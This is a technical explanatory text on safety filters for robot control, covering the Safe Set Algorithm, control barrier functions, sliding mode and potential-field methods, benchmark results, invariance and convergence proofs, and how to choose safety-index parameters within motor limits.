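### Potential fields and sliding mode

Wei and Liu showed in 2019 that two older methods differ from these only in how they choose the safety component. They write that component as α·L_gφᵀ, where each method computes the number α in its own way from two quantities. The first, μ = L_gφ·u^r/|L_gφ|², describes the reference control u^r that the learner proposed. The second, γ = (ξ − L_fφ)/|L_gφ|², describes the boundary of the safe controls when φ̇ may be at most ξ. In the running example, with ξ = −0.5, μ is 0.1 and γ is −0.792. The reference control breaks the constraint exactly when μ > γ, and the Safe Set Algorithm then replaces μ with γ.

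In a footnote to the extended version of the paper, Wei and Liu change the test to μ < γ and call the original inequality a typo, but they use μ > γ in the proof in the appendix. The running example confirms that μ > γ is right, since 0.1 is greater than −0.792 and the proposed control is unsafe.

Artificial potential fields subtract a constant c1 from μ whenever φ ≥ 0. They compute the push in ordinary space and then convert it into joint commands. Because the conversion usually has no exact inverse, Wei and Liu use a single step of gradient descent. For robots with acceleration control, the result is the same push along L_gφ. The sliding mode algorithm, which Gracia and colleagues published in 2013, also subtracts a constant, c2, but c2 must be large enough to make φ̇ negative in every state.

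That requirement makes the sliding mode algorithm overcorrect in most situations. For the robot that approaches at 4 metres per second with an L_fφ of 24, c2 must exceed 6 even if the learner proposes to coast. In the running example, the same constant adds 12 metres per second squared away from the obstacle, while the Safe Set Algorithm adds 1.783. A potential field with a smaller constant, such as 0.5, would add only 1, which is too little to stop the index from rising.

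The Safe Set Algorithm intervenes less often than the control barrier function, but it requires φ to fall at the same rate however small the danger. The barrier function corrects more gently, but it also corrects in safe states. Wei and Liu noticed that these weaknesses are complementary and combined the two methods into the *sublevel safe set algorithm*, which acts only when φ ≥ 0 and then requires φ to fall at a rate proportional to its value.

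| Method | When φ ≥ 0 | When φ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | Adds a push with a tuned constant | No change |
| Sliding mode | Adds a push large enough for every state | No change |
| Safe Set Algorithm | Index must fall by at least η per second | No change |
| Control barrier function | Index must fall by at least λφ per second | Index may rise by at most −λφ per second |
| Sublevel safe set | Index must fall by at least λφ per second | No change |

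Papers use the name inconsistently. Chen and Liu call their method the Safe Set Algorithm, but it uses the constraint in the last row. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check the constraint as well as the name.

### The 2019 benchmark

Wei and Liu built a simulator, the Benchmark of Interactive Safety, to compare the five methods. A robot and a simulated person each try to reach a series of goals in the same space. The robot is a ball with acceleration control (the same model as the point robot), a unicycle, a two-joint SCARA arm, or a four-joint arm. Wei and Liu tested each method on the same 40 scenarios, each lasting 30 seconds at 20 control steps per second, with the index d_min² − d² − k·ḋ. They varied d_min, k and each method's own constant to trace its trade-off between efficiency and safety.

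The simulated person imitated three human subjects, who had each steered the figure or contributed to a shared set of demonstrations covering 100 goals. Wei and Liu had it ignore the robot so that all methods faced identical movements and none could rely on the person to step aside. In additional trials with a person who did react, safer settings no longer led to fewer goals being reached, because the person cooperated.

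One score was the most goals a method reached without any collision. A dash means the method received no score because collisions occurred.

| Method | Ball | Unicycle | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Control barrier function | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe Set Algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | – | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
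| Potential field | 2.50 | – | 0.03 | 4.10 |

The combined method beat both of the methods it combines on all four robots, as Wei and Liu had predicted. But the sliding mode algorithm came first on the unicycle and the four-joint arm, which surprised them, and it beat the original Safe Set Algorithm on every robot. They don't explain why the Safe Set Algorithm failed on the two-joint arm. L_gφ is zero in some positions of such an arm, which makes the correction unreliable, but the barrier function method divides by the same quantity and still received a score.

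Wei and Liu also plotted efficiency against a safety score, and the combined method did best on this comparison in the large majority of tests. The score adds up the speed of approach at every step, with more weight at short distances. In the printed formula, however, moving away raises the score by about as much as approaching over the same distances lowers it. A close pass would then barely change the score, unless the software counted only approaches. The collision-free scores are easier to interpret, but they have no error bars, and the underlying framework assumes motors without limits.

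Sun and colleagues later ran the same five methods on simulated tasks for the Unitree G1 humanoid and reported how often each method solved the settings that another had solved. In the harder of two versions of a whole-body task, the control barrier function and the combined method each solved 96 percent of the settings that the Safe Set Algorithm solved, while sliding mode solved 66 percent and the potential field 60 percent. In the easier version, every method solved at least 95 percent. Sliding mode's strong results from 2019 therefore did not carry over to a robot with many more joints, while the three methods that compute their correction from a constraint performed almost equally well.

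### Faults that show up in the logs

For each control step, a useful log records φ, L_fφ, the length of L_gφ, the proposed and final controls, and whether the solver found a solution. Two common faults show up clearly in these values.

A problem occurs when L_gφ is close to zero, because the control then hardly affects the index. The length of the correction is the shortfall in the required rate divided by the length of L_gφ, which is 3.567/2 = 1.783 in the running example. If L_gφ were a hundred times shorter, the same shortfall would require a correction of 178 metres per second squared. The log shows sudden large corrections, or commands stuck at the actuator limits, whenever the length of L_gφ drops. This problem never arises for the point robot, but it does for an arm stretched out towards a person's hand.

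When L_gφ is zero, the control drops out of the inequality. If L_fφ is above −η, the programme has no solution. If it is at or below −η, every control satisfies the inequality, including a harmful one. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes the second case for barrier functions, where a control that has no effect on the index at that instant can still move the robot somewhere dangerous. A log with no corrections is therefore not evidence of safety when L_gφ is near zero. The monitor should report such states separately, and if they occur often, the designer probably needs a different index.

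The other fault is *chattering*, the repeated switching at φ = 0 caused by the jump in required braking there. In the earlier example, the robot approaches at 1 metre per second, now with a control step of 10 milliseconds. At 1.73 metres the monitor brakes at 1.98 metres per second squared, and after one step φ is about 0.005 below zero. The monitor then lets the robot coast, and φ rises by about 0.035 in the next step. It takes roughly six steps of braking to bring φ below zero again. In the log, φ stays close to zero while the commanded acceleration jumps between zero and nearly 2 metres per second squared more than ten times a second. On a real robot this can cause vibration and wear.

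Ames and colleagues raised the same objection in 2017 to a family of methods that act only on the boundary of the safe set. They proved that the control from their own quadratic programme has no jumps as long as the counterpart of L_gφ is not zero, but they could not guarantee this once they added actuator limits. Wei and Liu's combined method makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. In the example above, it still has to brake at 1.73 metres per second squared as soon as the index reaches zero. A designer can avoid the jump by phasing the constraint in over a band of negative values of φ, but the monitor then intervenes earlier.

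A barrier function can chatter too when it runs on a computer. The programme checks the control only at the start of each step, and the motors hold that control until the next step. If L_gφ is small and the robot is near the boundary, a large correction held for a whole step can overshoot. The 2024 paper on discrete-time implementations links this to chattering and violations. Comparing the predicted rate L_fφ + L_gφ·u with the actual change in φ over the step helps to find the cause. If the two differ but agree when the step is shortened, the step was too long. If they still differ, the model of the robot or the obstacle is probably wrong.

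## Checking what the guarantee covers

The quadratic programme limits how fast φ may change at the present instant. A guarantee that the robot keeps its distance for the whole run is stronger, and its proof assumes that the monitor can correct the control at every instant and that a safe control exists whenever the monitor has to act. Real monitors work in time steps, and motor limits can leave them without a safe control, so anyone installing one has to justify both assumptions separately.

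### The index cannot rise above zero

If the robot starts with φ ≤ 0 and the monitor keeps φ̇ ≤ 0 whenever φ is zero or positive, then φ never becomes positive. Suppose it were positive at some later time t. Position and velocity change continuously, so φ does too, and there must be a last moment before t at which φ was zero. Between that moment and t, φ is positive, so the monitor keeps φ̇ ≤ 0 and φ cannot grow. But φ would have to grow to get from zero to a positive value, which is a contradiction.

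*Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (Rui Chen, Zhao and Liu, 2023) uses an argument of this kind. (Rui Chen is not the Hongyi Chen of Chen and Liu.) The argument requires the monitor to act when φ is just above zero as well as when it is zero. Nagumo's condition concerns only the states where φ = 0, and it is not sufficient without two further requirements, which Ames and colleagues include in their theorem for barrier functions.

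The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the gradient of φ must not vanish where φ = 0. If a robot moves along a line at 1 metre per second and φ = x³, then φ̇ = 3x², which is zero at x = 0, yet the robot passes through that point and φ becomes positive. Second, the controller must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in control is at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. Without this, φ could obey φ̇ = 2√φ. Here φ̇ is zero at φ = 0, but φ = t² is a solution that starts at zero and grows.

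The point robot meets the gradient requirement, because φ changes by k for every metre per second of speed away from the obstacle. The Safe Set Algorithm doesn't meet the continuity requirement, because its control can jump at φ = 0. The argument based on the last moment when φ = 0 still holds, because it requires only φ itself to be continuous.

### From the index to the distance

A negative index is useful only if it keeps the robot away from the obstacle. For the index φ = d_min² − d² − k·ḋ, the inequality φ ≤ 0 rearranges to

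ḋ ≥ (d_min² − d²)/k.

To turn this speed limit into a statement about distance, let y = d² − d_min², which is zero or positive exactly when the robot is far enough away. Its rate of change is 2d·ḋ, so

ẏ ≥ −(2d/k)·y.

Now multiply y by E, the exponential of the integral of 2d/k from the start to the present. E is always positive and grows at the rate (2d/k)·E, so the product changes at the rate

(ẏ + (2d/k)·y)·E ≥ 0.

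The product y·E therefore never decreases. If y starts at zero or above, it stays there, and the robot never comes closer than d_min.

If the robot in the running example (d_min = 1 and k = 2) starts 1.5 metres away and always approaches as fast as the index allows, its distance is 1.159 metres after one second, 1.020 after three and 1.003 after five. It keeps getting closer to the 1-metre boundary but never reaches it.

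### Why the robot must start in two sets at once

The proof used φ ≤ 0 throughout and y ≥ 0 at the start. The set that the robot cannot leave is therefore the intersection of φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0. Four states of the point robot illustrate the possible combinations:

| Distance and motion | φ0 | φ | In the intersection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m, approaching at 0.5 m/s | −0.5 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 1.5 m, approaching at 1 m/s | −0.5 | 0.75 | No, too fast |
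| 0.8 m, moving away at 0.5 m/s | 0.2 | −0.64 | No, too close |
| 0.8 m, at rest | 0.2 | 0.36 | No, too close |

The whole safe set φ0 ≤ 0 can't be invariant, because it includes states where the robot is moving too fast to stop in time. The set φ ≤ 0 is invariant by the first argument, but it includes states where the robot is already too close and is moving away.

Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon University combines the conditions by taking the larger of φ and φ0 as a single index, which is zero or negative exactly in the intersection. This index is convenient for describing the set, but the monitor still has to constrain φ. If the robot is 0.8 metres away and moving away at 0.2 metres per second, φ is −0.04 and φ0 is 0.2, so the combined index equals φ0. Its rate of change is −0.2, and no acceleration can change that rate at that instant. A monitor that required the combined index to fall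 by 0.5 per second would therefore find no safe control.

An index with more derivative terms needs more conditions. Chen and colleagues build it as a chain similar to that of Tan and colleagues, with positive constants a1, a2 and so on:

φ1 = φ0 + a1·φ̇0, φ2 = φ1 + a2·φ̇1, and so on.

If φ2 stays at or below zero, φ1 must fall whenever it is positive, so it cannot rise above zero. By the same reasoning, φ0 cannot rise above zero either. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to start with every function in the chain at or below zero, not just φ0 and the last one.

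Keeping φ2 at or below zero may not keep φ0 there if φ1 starts above zero. For example, suppose a robot with jerk control is 1.5 metres from an obstacle, approaching head-on at 1 metre per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. With a1 and a2 both equal to 1 second, φ0 starts at −0.5, φ1 at 0.5 and φ2 at 0. If φ2 stays at zero, φ0 follows the curve 0.5(t − 1)e^(−t). It becomes positive after one second and peaks at 0.068 after two, when the robot is 0.932 metres from the obstacle.

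In their 2014 proof, Liu and Tomizuka assumed without justification that the index is positive in every state that the robot cannot reach under the monitor. Chen and colleagues wrote a newer proof partly to avoid this assumption, but it covers only the plain form of the index, without the reshaped specification d_min² − d². For the point robot, the calculation with y covers the reshaped form.

### How long the index takes to return to zero

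In the running example, the robot starts with an index of 0.75, outside the invariant set, so the results proved so far don't apply to it. The required rate of fall still limits how long it stays outside. If φ̇ ≤ −η while φ is positive, then φ(t) ≤ φ(0) − ηt, and φ reaches zero within φ(0)/η. With η = 0.5, this takes at most 1.5 seconds.

The rate η has to be positive. Zhao and colleagues set it to zero in their continuous-time design rule, which is enough for invariance but would let the index stay at 0.75 forever. They point out that such a monitor cannot bring the robot back from danger, and use a positive rate in their discrete-time version.

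Even a positive rate does not guarantee that the robot keeps its distance while the index falls to zero. Suppose the learner keeps pushing towards the obstacle, so that the index falls at exactly 0.5 per second. Integrating ḋ = (1 − d² − φ)/2 numerically from 1.5 metres shows that the robot crosses the 1-metre boundary after about 1.25 seconds. When the index reaches zero at 1.5 seconds, the robot is at 0.993 metres. With η = 1, the index reaches zero after 0.75 seconds, while the robot is still at 1.13 metres, and the invariance proof applies from then on. The faster rate requires harder braking at the start, 1.833 instead of 1.583 metres per second squared.

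A proportional rate gives a weaker result. If φ̇ ≤ −λφ, then φ·e^(λt) never increases, so

φ(t) ≤ φ(0)·e^(−λt).

With λ = 1, an index that starts at 0.75 is at most 0.167 after 1.5 seconds and 0.005 after five. The bound is always positive, so an index that falls at exactly the required rate never reaches zero. It may reach zero if the learner proposes to brake harder, but the constraint doesn't require that. Ames and colleagues accordingly claim only asymptotic stability for barrier functions, which means that a robot outside the safe set approaches it over time.

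Chen and Liu state that using the proportional rate when φ ≥ 0 ensures finite-time convergence to the safe set, but their constraint does not guarantee this. The weaker property they mention a few lines later, "global attractiveness", fits the proportional rate better. Their invariance claim still holds, because the index cannot rise under this rate when φ ≥ 0. The difference may seem small in practice, since an index of 0.005 at 1.5 metres corresponds to an excess speed of only 2.5 millimetres per second. It still matters because the invariance proof requires φ ≤ 0 at the start, and a system that starts above zero is not guaranteed to meet that condition within any bounded time.

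The simplest repair is to go back to a constant rate. Another is to make the required rate proportional to a fractional power of the index:

φ̇ ≤ −c·φ^ρ, with c > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

*Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives this condition for barrier functions. The required rate is the constant one when ρ = 0 and approaches the proportional one as ρ approaches 1. For ρ = 1/2, the square root of φ falls by at least c/2 per second, so φ reaches zero in finite time. For general ρ, the time is at most φ(0)^(1−ρ)/(c(1−ρ)).

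Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* that a fractional power can cause chattering because its slope becomes infinite at zero. With c = 1 and ρ = 1/2, increasing φ from 0 to 0.0001 raises the required rate from 0 to 0.01, a change 100 times as large as the change in φ. Small measurement errors near zero therefore produce disproportionate corrections.

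They keep the proportional rate and move its target. In their sign convention, the target lies slightly above zero, on the safe side. For the safety index this means a target of −r, with r positive, and the condition becomes

φ̇ ≤ −λ(φ + r).

The index now approaches −r without necessarily reaching it, and it passes zero within ln((φ(0) + r)/r)/λ seconds. A larger r shortens this time but requires a stronger correction from the start.

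For the running example, the four demands compare as follows:

| Demand on φ̇ | Longest time from 0.75 to zero | Required fall at φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, η = 0.5 | 1.50 s | 0.5 per second |
| Proportional, λ = 1 | No limit | 0 |
| Fractional, c = 1 and ρ = 1/2 | 1.73 s | 0 |
| Shifted target, λ = 1 and r = 0.25 | 1.39 s | 0.25 per second |

Li and colleagues impose the shifted constraint on both sides of φ = 0 while the robot recovers, so the required rate of change in φ does not jump there. A monitor that acts only when φ ≥ 0 would still switch abruptly between imposing no constraint and requiring φ to fall by 0.25 per second.

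### The distance needs a margin

Once φ is at or below zero, the robot may still be too close. The condition ḋ ≥ (d_min² − d²)/k then requires it to move away, but the minimum speed shrinks to zero as d approaches d_min.

If a robot starts 0.8 metres from the obstacle and its distance follows d = 1 − 0.2e^(−t), its speed away from the obstacle is 0.2e^(−t). With k = 2, its index is −0.04e^(−2t), which is always negative, so the monitor never acts. The robot keeps moving away but never reaches a distance of 1 metre.

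This example also contradicts a theorem by Chen and colleagues, who claim that the robot enters the whole intersection in finite time. They correctly prove that the last function in the chain reaches zero. They also show that each earlier function falls while it is positive, and infer that it must reach zero, but a function that decays exponentially keeps falling without ever reaching zero. With the plain index d_min − d − k·ḋ and k = 2 seconds, the same robot has an index of −0.2e^(−t), which is again negative throughout.

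The problem would have been very hard to detect in the simulation. The vehicle reached the intersection in all ten runs and committed no violations afterwards. But with the synthesized k = 0.01 and a top speed of 1, a vehicle closer than the required distance of 1 can have a negative index only in a layer 0.01 thick.

A positive margin σ solves the problem. With φ = σ + d_min² − d² − k·ḋ, the inequality φ ≤ 0 gives

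ḋ ≥ (σ + d_min² − d²)/k,

which is at least σ/k whenever d ≤ d_min. The robot now has a minimum speed all the way to the boundary, and it restores the required distance within k(d_min − d)/σ seconds, where d is its distance when φ reaches zero. For σ = 0.1 and k = 2, the minimum speed is 0.05 metres per second, so a robot at 0.8 metres needs at most 4 seconds. The bound is cautious, because the required speed is higher further inside the forbidden zone. Integrating the full inequality gives 1.65 seconds.

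The margin in effect raises the required distance from 1 metre to √1.1, or about 1.049, metres. The robot may take forever to reach the larger distance, but it passes 1 metre on the way.

Zhao and colleagues derive the bound ḋ ≥ σ/k at d = d_min and use it to prove invariance. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) applies the same idea to recovery. It separates states with a positive index from states where the index is low enough but the robot is too close, and shows that a large enough margin brings the robot out of the second group in finite time. Its proof is for discrete time, where the margin must also cover the error of each time step.

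The time limits for the two stages add up. Suppose a person walks up to a resting robot and stops 0.8 metres away. With σ = 0.1, the index is 0.46, and at η = 0.5 it reaches zero within 0.92 seconds. The robot does not come closer during that time, because φ̇ ≤ −0.5 makes it start moving away at once. It then needs at most another 4 seconds to restore the required distance, for a total of at most 4.92 seconds.

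### Assumptions to check

The conclusions differ in where the robot may start and in what the monitor must be able to do:

| Conclusion | Start | Required rate | Safe control must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ stays at or below zero | φ ≤ 0 | φ̇ ≤ 0 when φ ≥ 0 | Near φ = 0 |
| The robot also keeps its distance | φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 | φ̇ ≤ 0 when φ ≥ 0 | Near φ = 0 |
| φ approaches zero | Any state | φ̇ ≤ −λφ when φ > 0 | Wherever φ > 0 |
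| φ reaches zero within φ(0)/η | Any state | φ̇ ≤ −η when φ > 0 | Wherever φ > 0 |
| The robot regains its distance in finite time | Any state | φ̇ ≤ −η when φ ≥ 0, and σ > 0 in the index | Wherever φ ≥ 0 |

The rows about distance apply to an index with one derivative term and a positive k. All five rows also depend on the following:

- **Continuous correction.** The monitor checks and corrects the control at every instant, not once per time step.
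- **An exact state and model.** The predicted rate L_fφ + L_gφ·u must equal the true φ̇. In the running example, an obstacle that unexpectedly accelerates towards the robot at 1 metre per second squared turns a planned fall of 0.5 per second into a rise of 1.5.
- **An index that does not jump.** Chen and colleagues use the nearest obstacle at each step, which can break this assumption. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second from one obstacle towards another 3 metres away from the first, the nearest obstacle changes halfway. With the running example's constants, the index jumps there from −3.25 to 0.75. A separate constraint for each obstacle removes this jump.
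- **A complete specification.** The proofs protect only what φ0 measures. A robot that keeps 1 metre from the obstacle can still drive into a wall that has no index of its own.

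## Choosing the parameters so that a safe control always exists

The guarantees hold only if a safe control exists whenever the monitor has to act. The running example broke this condition with k = 2, because the robot had to accelerate away from the obstacle at 1.583 metres per second squared, and motors limited to 1.5 could not do that. The designer usually can't change the motors, but can choose k, n and σ so that the index never requires more acceleration than the motors can produce. In the calculations below, the point robot can accelerate at up to 1.5 metres per second squared in any direction, and its top speed is 1.2 metres per second.

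### Unlimited and limited control

If the motors can produce unlimited acceleration, the constraint L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ −η has a solution whenever L_gφ is not zero, because a large enough acceleration opposite to L_gφ outweighs any value of L_fφ. Liu and Tomizuka's original guarantee relies on this.

The motors' limits put a lower bound on L_gφ·u. For the point robot, this bound is −1.5k, which it reaches by accelerating fully away from the obstacle. Suppose the robot drives straight at the obstacle at top speed, with k = 2 and n = 2. The safety index reaches zero at 1.84 metres, where L_fφ is 4.43. Full braking subtracts only 3, so the index keeps rising by 1.43 per second.

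This robot can still avoid the obstacle. It needs 0.48 metres to stop, so full braking would halt it at 1.36 metres. But the quadratic programme has no solution when the monitor should take over, and the invariance proof no longer applies.

### Finding the worst case

Zhao and colleagues derive a condition on the constants that rules out such states. For their steered vehicle, with speed v, acceleration a, angle α to the obstacle and turn rate w as before, the index changes at the rate

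φ̇ = n·d^(n−1)·v·cos α + k·a·cos α − k·v·w·sin α.

In every state with φ ≥ 0, some available a and w must make this zero or less. If the vehicle is at rest, a = 0 keeps the index level. If it is moving away from the obstacle or at right angles to it, a = w = 0 is enough. That leaves the states in which it is approaching. There, v·cos α is positive, and dividing by k·v·cos α gives

−a/v + w·tan α ≥ n·d^(n−1)/k.

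The left side depends on what the motors can do, and the right side on where the vehicle is. The most favourable control is full braking, a = a_min, the most negative acceleration available. Turning in the correct direction can only increase the left side.

The least favourable state follows from three observations. The right side grows with distance if n is greater than 1, and φ ≥ 0 allows a distance of at most (σ + d_minⁿ + k·v·cos α)^(1/n), so the hardest state lies on the boundary φ = 0. A head-on approach makes this distance as large as possible and leaves turning without any immediate effect. Top speed, v = v_max, lowers the left side and raises the right. Inserting all of this gives the design rule:

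n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max.

For n = 1, the rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/(−a_min), so k must be at least the time the vehicle needs to stop from top speed. For n below 1, the right side of the earlier inequality would shrink as distance increases, and the derivation would no longer hold.

The same rule works for the point robot because it can always accelerate directly away from the obstacle at full strength, and any sideways speed lowers φ̇ further.

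### What the rule assumes

The speeds and accelerations in the rule are relative to the obstacle. Zhao and colleagues assume that they are bounded, that a and w can both be zero, and that some control produces every combination of a and w within the bounds. This is a strong assumption for a moving obstacle. If a person can accelerate towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second squared, a robot that brakes at 1.5 is guaranteed only 1.0 of relative braking. The person's walking speed also adds to v_max.

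The rule also assumes that at most one obstacle has an index of zero or more at any time, because two such obstacles could require opposite accelerations. It also treats time as continuous, and Zhao and colleagues derive a different rule for controllers that work in time steps.

Finally, the rule sets η = 0, so it gives invariance but no recovery. The point robot can have a positive η if the designer chooses k large enough that n·d^(n−1)·v_max + η ≤ 1.5k at the boundary. If a vehicle can accelerate only along its heading and is at rest with the obstacle exactly to its side, neither accelerating nor turning changes the index at that instant, so no choice of k makes a positive η possible. Zhao and colleagues' discrete-time rule handles this case by reducing η as the obstacle moves to the side.

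### The rule in numbers

For the point robot, d_min is 1, σ is 0 and −a_min/v_max is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. With n = 2, the rule becomes

2√(1 + 1.2k)/k ≤ 1.25.

Squaring and solving for k gives a minimum of about 3.75. At top speed, the index then reaches zero at √(1 + 1.2 × 3.75) ≈ 2.35 metres, where the monitor starts acting. With n = 1, k must be at least 0.8, and the monitor starts acting at 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96 metres.

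The larger k also fixes the running example. At 1.5 metres with k = 3.75, making the index fall by 0.5 per second requires an acceleration of 0.77 away from the obstacle, well within the limit of 1.5.

Braking alone requires much less room. A robot at 1.2 metres per second needs 1.2²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.48 metres to stop, so it could wait until 1.48 metres. The monitor intervenes 0.48 metres earlier than necessary with n = 1 and 0.87 metres earlier with n = 2. The fastest approach that each index tolerates, in metres per second, shows where the excess caution comes from:

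| Distance | n = 2, k = 3.75 | n = 1, k = 0.8 | Limit set by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 m | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.96 m | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.48 m | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1.10 m | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The rule fits the index to the motors at a single state, the head-on approach at top speed. A robot that slows down just enough to keep φ at zero brakes fully in that state and then brakes less and less. At 1.48 metres, it brakes at 0.75 metres per second squared with n = 1 and at 0.25 with n = 2. For n = 1, it slows down over twice the stopping distance, whatever the top speed.

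A designer could put the stopping distance into the index. For a head-on approach at speed s, φ = 1 − d + s²/3 reaches zero exactly where the robot has to start braking. But from then on, only full braking keeps the index from rising, so there is no margin for a positive η or for an error in the assumed braking. If a slippery floor reduced the braking from 1.5 to 1.2, a robot that started to brake at 1.48 metres would stop at 0.88 metres. Some of the extra distance is therefore useful, although the designer can't choose how much under the rule.

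A positive η raises the minimum k and makes the monitor act from farther away. With η = 0.5 and n = 1, the point robot needs k of at least 1.13, and the monitor acts from 2.36 metres. With n = 2, it needs k of at least 4.31, and the monitor acts from 2.48 metres. The choice of n affects this distance much less than it does when η = 0.

### Tests of k

Zhao and colleagues also examined how k affects the set of safe controls in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. They picked a random state with a positive index and plotted how each combination of driving and turning commands changed the index over one step. No command in the allowed range lowered an index based on distance alone. Some commands lowered the index σ + d_min² − d² − k·ḋ, and more did as k increased.

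This result follows from the constraint. In the running example's state, the acceleration that keeps the index constant is 1.333 metres per second squared for k = 2 and 0.583 for k = 4. A larger k therefore requires less acceleration here, but it also makes the monitor act earlier.

Zhao and colleagues found that the average reward fell as k increased in a task where a robot had to reach a goal among four hazardous areas. They concluded that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe control in every state. The plots show only one state and the reward comparison covers only one task, but both results agree with the geometry.

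The main training runs used n = 1, with k = 0.375 for hazards of radius 0.05 and k = 0.5 for hazards of radius 0.15. The design rule does not require this difference, because d_min drops out when n = 1. If the robot can stop from top speed within 0.375 seconds, k = 0.375 satisfies the rule for both hazard sizes.

### Letting a solver find the proof

The worst case was easy to find because the vehicle moves on a plane and only a few quantities matter. An arm with several joints has no obvious worst state, and its infinitely many states can't be checked individually. In *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2022) turn the search into an optimisation problem. They write down the conditions for a state on the boundary φ = 0 where even the best control doesn't lower the index. They then look for constants for which no state can satisfy all of these conditions.

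The point robot with n = 1 gives a small example. When it approaches head-on at speed s, full braking gives φ̇ = s − 1.5k. A bad state would therefore satisfy both

s − 1.5k ≥ 0 and 1.2 − s ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1.2 − 1.5k ≥ 0. This is false for every k above 0.8, which proves that no bad state exists for those values. The result matches the hand-derived rule, except that it excludes k = 0.8, because the method requires the index to fall rather than stay level.

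For more complicated robots, the solver multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number before adding them. The aim is an identity of the form

−1 = p0 + p1·γ1 + p2·γ2 + …,

where every γ is an expression that is non-negative in a bad state, and p0 is a polynomial that is never negative. In a bad state the right side would be at least zero, but the left side is −1. To make sure that p0 is never negative, the solver requires it to be a sum of squares. This is the case if p0 can be written with a matrix of coefficients that has no negative eigenvalues. A theorem from algebraic geometry, the *Positivstellensatz*, states that if there are no bad states, a proof of this general kind exists.

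The theorem applies to polynomials, but a robot arm's equations contain sines and cosines. Zhao and colleagues replace sin θ and cos θ with two new variables and add the condition that their squares sum to 1. They also check for a safe control only on the boundary φ = 0. Earlier sum-of-squares methods required one in every possible state, which rules out many usable indices. They tested the method on ground vehicles and on robot arms with different numbers of joints, and report that the resulting indices ensured a safe control existed.

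The method has two practical weaknesses. The best motor limit for each control depends on the sign of its entry in L_gφ, so the solver needs a separate proof for each possible combination of signs. Two controls have four combinations, and the 20 joints used in the humanoid trials have about a million, although some may never occur. The general theorem also allows polynomial multipliers, but Zhao and colleagues restrict most of them to constants to keep the problem small, so the solver may fail even when a good index exists.

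Another difficulty is that the problem contains products of the unknown constants and the multipliers, so it is not convex and a solver can get stuck. *Convex Co-Design of Control Barrier Functions and Safe Feedback Controllers*, by Wang, Margellos and colleagues (2024), avoids this for linear systems by finding the barrier function and a controller together in a single convex problem that includes the motor limits. In their example of a car on a line, however, the computed set excluded some safe states in which the car was already moving away from the obstacle. They recovered some of these states by joining the set with another one.

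### Limits that depend on the state

A motor's limits often change with speed. For instance, a four-legged robot can accelerate forward from rest but not at its top speed. Chen and colleagues extend the sum-of-squares method to such limits. Their conditions also cover every state with φ ≥ 0, not only the boundary, and require the index to fall faster than η. A solution is therefore meant to guarantee recovery as well as invariance.

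In the simulated vehicle test, the solver took about 25 seconds on average to find k = 0.01. This k is so small because the test assumes the vehicle can reach any permitted speed, from 1 metre per second forwards to 1 backwards, within one time step of 0.01 seconds. At top speed, it can therefore brake at 200 metres per second squared. With k = 0.01, full braking in a head-on approach lowers the index by 1 per second at any speed. A real vehicle brakes much less sharply, so it would need a much larger k.

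The example also does not always meet its own requirement. When the vehicle is at rest, too close to the obstacle and exactly side-on to it, the index must fall by more than 0.001 per second, but no control changes it. No valid proof of the requirement can therefore exist, and the paper does not explain why the solver accepted one. The simulation was unlikely to reveal the problem, because at rest it arises only within about 0.06 degrees of exactly side-on. For a vehicle limited to 1.5 metres per second squared, with k = 1.13 and η = 0.5, it would arise within about 17 degrees.

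### Searching and learning from samples

Choosing the constants by sampling avoids the algebra. An evolutionary search, for example, tries many sets of constants and checks each one on a grid of states. With ten values per dimension, the grid has 10,000 states for a robot with four state variables and 10 billion for a robot with ten.

A grid check can also miss states that have no safe control. With n = 2 and k = 3.7, just below the minimum, the point robot lacks a safe control only at speeds above about 1.19 metres per second and in a band of distances at most 2 centimetres wide. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 in speed and distance would miss all of these states. The shortfall in braking is tiny here, but checking only the grid points doesn't show how large it might be between them.

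Neural networks can represent a wider range of indices than a formula with three constants. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural index by adversarial optimisation on problems with more than ten dimensions. The training looks for states where the motor limits leave no safe control, then changes the network to remove them. But the search can get stuck, so finding no such states does not prove that none exist. The group lists provably safe neural indices among its unsolved problems.

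### Retuning when the robot changes

An index that guarantees a safe control for the unloaded robot may not do so after the robot picks up a load. If a payload increases the point robot's mass by a quarter, the same motors can brake at only 1.2 metres per second squared. With n = 1, the minimum k rises from 0.8 to 1, and the monitor has to start acting at 2.2 metres instead of 1.96.

In this case the designer can apply the rule again. Recomputing an index with a sum-of-squares solver takes longer. For the simulated vehicle above, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report more than ten minutes in *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend*, although the earlier paper reports 25 seconds. Either time would be too long for a moving robot.

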